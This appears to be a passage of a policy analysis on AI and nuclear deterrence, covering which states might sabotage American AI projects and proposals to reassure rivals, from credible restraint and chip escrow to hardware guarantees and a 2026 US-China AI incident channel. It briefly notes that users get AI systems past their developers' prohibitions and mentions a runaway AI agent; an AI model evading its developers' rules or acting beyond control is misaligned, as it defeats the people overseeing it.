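China would find it easier than any other rival to disrupt American AI, and it has much to lose if the United States gains a decisive advantage. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as threats, so Chinese leaders would find an American promise of restraint hard to believe. They also have a good alternative to attacking, which is to copy or steal American advances and stay close behind. The main weakness of that plan is China's shortage of computing power. Even with the same models as the United States, China might fall further behind if it had far fewer chips to run them on.

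China also has AI projects that the United States could sabotage in return. This gives China a reason for caution and lets it offer to slow down if the United States does. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. Quiet hacking therefore suits it much better than an open attack. A war over Taiwan would change that, since the two countries would already be fighting and strikes on data centres would seem less extreme.

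Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot compete in AI. The United States would have few important Russian AI projects to sabotage in reply, and Russia can offer no slowdown of its own in exchange for American restraint. Russia may also be more willing than China to use covert attacks, since European governments have accused it of arson and other such attacks since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

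But Russia's large arsenal also gives it less to fear, because it could probably deter an invasion even if it fell far behind. Crippling American AI would not solve Russia's problem, because China would take the lead and Russia would depend on a stronger neighbour. To prevent any country from gaining a decisive advantage, Russia would have to hold back both countries for years. It therefore has the strongest motive for occasional disruption but no clear reason to risk nuclear war.

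Most writing on MAIM concerns the great powers, but the smaller nuclear states would face the same technology with fewer weapons. Britain, France and Israel are close partners of the United States and would be more likely to ask for a share of its AI than to attack it. India and Pakistan each worry mainly about a neighbour. If one of them obtained advanced AI from an American or Chinese supplier, the other might want to stop it, but the most important data centres would belong to a much stronger country.

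North Korea has the best reason to be afraid, since its arsenal is small and its enemies are rich. It also has skilled hackers, who have stolen large sums from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. But a physical attack on American or South Korean data centres could provoke the disarming strike it fears. Its leaders would probably do better to hide more launchers and automate their retaliation. Horowitz suggests they might be tempted to automate it.

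When there are several possible saboteurs, the victim may retaliate against the wrong country, a risk that two-player models leave out. Suppose a fire destroys a large American data centre during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese or Russian agents may have started it, or criminals working for either country, or it may have been an accident. Delaney's list includes hiring local criminals because the victim could not easily tell who was responsible. American leaders would be most likely to suspect China, the country they were already confronting. China could then face retaliation for a Russian attack, and MAIM's ladder would give it no way to prove that it had not taken the first step.

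## Proposals to reassure states that fear losing their deterrent

Mutual sabotage would let a weaker state protect itself by damaging its rival's AI. Other proposals would instead reduce the reasons for attacking that AI. Under some, the leading state would show that it will not abuse its lead. Others would make attacks less likely to succeed or preserve the weaker state's ability to retaliate.

### What the United States would promise

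In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the researchers Liam Patell and Oliver Guest define restraint as a decision by the United States not to "trample" its rivals, even if AI makes it easy. Trampling means exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. The United States could still build the AI and keep its lead. The proposal therefore addresses the fourth premise of the case for acting early, that a rising state cannot credibly promise to hold back.

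Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They direct most of their proposals at the US government, although private companies build American AI. Foreign governments may not distinguish between those companies and the American state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

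Any such promise faces two difficulties. First, a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may be too small to do so once AI has made it far richer and stronger. A trillion dollars is about 3 percent of what the American economy produces in a year, but would be 0.3 percent if AI made the economy ten times larger. Second, a government's intentions can change. A president who sincerely promises restraint might reconsider once domination became easy, and later presidents might not keep the promise. Reagan's offer to share missile defences had this second weakness.

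### Which costs make a promise believable

Patell and Guest examine four kinds of cost that a government could accept to show that it means what it says.

| Type of cost | When the government pays | Example | Effect on a government that wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later, if it breaks the promise | damage to its reputation after a public pledge | restrains it if the penalty exceeds the gain |
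| Sunk cost | now, whatever it does later | money spent to show good faith | none |
| Instalment cost | later, whatever it does | the upkeep of a foreign base | none |
| Reducible cost | now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | assets that a third country holds | restrains it if the assets are worth more than the gain |

In the model, an aggressive government gains V from dominating its rival and pays a penalty m for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. If V is 100 and the damage to its reputation makes m 20, the government still gains 80 by breaking its promise. Spending 20 in advance does even less to restrain it, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its promise.

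The rival also cannot learn much from the sacrifices the government is willing to make. An aggressive government wants to avoid a preventive attack at least as much as a restrained one does, so it will make the same sacrifices and wait until it is strong enough to dominate. In the model, the two behave differently only if the aggressive government would rather fight immediately than accept a promise it would have to keep.

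### Measures the government could take now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. American diplomats could repeat the promise regularly, which would at least show that the current government had not changed its mind. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. But users often get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

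Congress could demand more information about secret weapons derived from AI, including those the Pentagon now describes to only a few legislators. It could also require the president to consult it before using force. The wording of that requirement would matter. A bill proposed in 2014 applied to combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no troops and be over in hours.

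A foreign government could easily check that such laws existed but not that a president would obey them. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. New laws might also cause alarm by suggesting that the United States was about to acquire the weapons they covered. If the United States gained its lead within months, Congress would probably not have time to pass such laws.

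### Deposits, locked weapons and kill switches

Patell and Guest describe three mechanisms, all more speculative, for reassuring a rival that needs stronger evidence. Under an escrow arrangement, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States trampled a rival's interests, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host could also count the chips, which would make this promise easier to verify than most. But the United States might capture the chips by force, and China might not accept a host friendly enough for the United States to trust.

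"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. The rival would have to be sure that nobody could remove the lock or deceive the sensors, and that the United States had few unlocked weapons. The last condition would be very hard to meet while the United States kept its existing nuclear missiles.

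The third mechanism would automatically damage or lock important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. It would work like Perimeter, but against its owner's assets. An enemy could disable American AI by faking the signals of such a strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a milder automatic penalty, under which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

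Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to give up so much control at present. These mechanisms would also take a long time to design and test, so they would help little if one state suddenly gained a lead.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

A rival that fears domination by the United States has to judge whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that advantage to dominate others. Suppose the rival sees a 60 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 75 percent chance that the United States will get it. The rival then sees a 45 percent chance that the United States will have the power to dominate it. If the rival thinks the United States would use that power two times out of three, it puts its overall risk of being dominated at 30 percent.

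In the earlier example of a limited attack with a 10 percent risk of nuclear escalation, waiting becomes the better choice once the rival sees a less than roughly 28 percent chance that the United States will both gain the advantage and act aggressively. The United States would therefore only have to lower the rival's estimate of American aggression from 67 percent to just under 63 percent. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, that estimate would have to fall below about 28 percent.

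Patell and Guest point out that a promise might also only need to last until the rival catches up. If China is about seven months behind, as Pimpale estimates, it would need much less trust in that promise than if it expected to stay behind forever.

Reassurance would be hardest if the United States gained a sudden lead, because the rival would no longer doubt American power and the United States would have no time to prove its intentions. Modest reassurance measures are therefore most useful well before anyone knows whether a decisive advantage is possible.

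### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, proposes a plan for the United States that relies less on promises. The plan has two main parts: making the country's AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little, and quickly developing countermeasures as rivals find military uses for AI. It aims to avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first, without slowing AI development or trying to win the race.

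In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, gives examples of resilience. The United States could disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities, defend them actively, and build spare capacity. He compares this to the secure second-strike capability that kept the peace in the Cold War. He also proposes formal American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI projects.

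Frelinger and Mueller oppose an all-out sprint to AGI because they think it is dangerous to believe that the first state to get there will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. An anonymous blog review of their paper, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), lists five assumptions that they say a sprint depends on: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, they last, rivals do not attack, and society copes with the disruption. The review is weak evidence of what the paper says, but the argument is sound. If each assumption had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

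Mueller had already argued against attacking rivals' AI in the critique of MAIM he wrote with Rehman and Mazarr. As Mazarr summarises it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence first could also block the attack. With no clear threshold for attacking, each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

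Resilience weakens the fifth premise, that acting now is better than waiting, because an attack on well-protected AI would probably fail. But Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a low chance of success does not deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying. A hacking operation with a 5 percent chance of preventing a loss of 80 has an expected benefit of 4, so a government that expected to lose 1 by trying would still go ahead. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures address the second premise, but only for the United States, whose deterrent they would help protect.

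Chinese leaders who feared for their missiles would have just as much to fear after the United States protected its data centres. They might see this protection as a sign that the United States was preparing to pull far ahead. The anonymous review raises the same objection. If quiet sabotage no longer worked, Chinese leaders would have to choose between accepting the danger and attacking more violently. Rideout would reassure China only if China could protect its own AI and nuclear forces equally well.

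The plan needs no agreement and therefore no inspections, but dispersing data centres takes years. A state that gained a large lead within months could exploit it before its rivals had countermeasures. Mueller considers this unlikely. Writing in 2025, he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thought economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, though he admits that leaders who expected a sudden change might still act rashly.

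### Guarantees built into AI chips

Special hardware could make some promises about AI easier to check. In *Part III* of a series on the technology, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a security processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could certify what the chip had done and enforce rules on what it did next. For example, it might show that a data centre had trained no model larger than an agreed size.

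China would have good reason to distrust a processor designed in America. Aarne and Petrie note that the US National Security Agency is suspected of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. They suggest that the two countries could design the processor jointly, or that each could supply its own, with the chip locking if the two processors' outputs differed. International inspectors would oversee production and test a random sample of the finished devices.

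Inspectors who tested one device in 1,000 would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one fake if there were 1,000 fakes, but less than a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Testing at this rate could help expose a large secret training project, which needs many chips. It would do much less to prevent theft, because an attacker might need to compromise only one device to copy a finished model.

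These guarantees could weaken the third premise, that a rival will be able to dominate, if they kept any country from getting far ahead. They could also help with the fourth by making it possible to check a promise to limit AI training. But they could not show that an American project was harmless to China's deterrent. A general research model trained within the rules might still help to design a better underwater drone. China also could not learn from the chips where the United States had placed its sensors or how it planned to use them.

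Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing the technology could take several years. Governments would also have to register or replace powerful chips that lacked the processor. If a lead appeared sooner, governments would have to rely on what they could already observe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage points out that large data centres are visible and that few companies make the best chips, so governments can estimate one another's computing power. They find it harder to tell who controls it, what it is used for, and how good the algorithms are.

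### Leaving the rival able to retaliate

An older remedy is for each state to leave the other able to retaliate after a first strike. The ABM Treaty did this by limiting missile defences. A state can also tolerate a rival's efforts to hide or protect its weapons. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces during the Cold War to preserve stability rather than to win a war.

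Making a state's weapons harder to destroy can preserve more of its deterrent than limiting a rival's shield. In the earlier example, 60 of China's 600 warheads survive an American strike and a shield stops 30 of them. If the United States gave up the shield, all 60 would get through. But if China had hidden 200 of the 600 beyond the strike's reach, 240 would survive and 210 would get past the same shield.

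This restraint removes the second premise, that AI will cancel the deterrent, without requiring the threatened state to trust its rival's intentions. It can also extend to command networks. Brundage argues that, in all but a few cases, the United States and China would each prefer the other to have secure control of its nuclear weapons.

Satellites can help to verify limits on silos, radars and interceptors, but not on software that finds missile trucks or submarines. A secret advance in such software could make a state's force vulnerable even while both sides kept to every limit that satellites can help to verify. There would be more room for error if the rival tolerated a larger and better-hidden force. Submarines already at sea would also protect the state as soon as its rival gained a lead, whereas new ones would take years to build. Tolerated vulnerability is therefore the remedy best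 able to cope with a lead of a few months, provided the survivable forces already exist.

In exchange for this stability, the United States would have to accept more destruction if deterrence failed. Its current policy conflicts with this, since Trump wants Golden Dome to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States would be even less willing to tolerate a more secure North Korean arsenal.

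### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI, but their public agenda does not include nuclear forces. In September 2026, officials discussed AI during economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after Trump and Xi met later that month, the two governments agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November.

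Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the plans in a speech in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". They also intend to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi planned to meet there around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

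Bessent's point about human judgement might cover the 2024 pledge on nuclear decisions, but he was speaking about AI in general. Officials may say more in private, but the public agenda includes nothing about missile defences, submarine tracking or attacks on command networks, the developments most likely to make a state fear losing its deterrent.

The warning channel needs much more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that word of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Chris McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already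 be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

A working channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would not remove any of the five premises, because it would not make either side's weapons safer or its promises more binding. Brundage notes that governments set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis showed how badly they needed them. The United States and China are trying to build this channel before a comparable crisis over AI.
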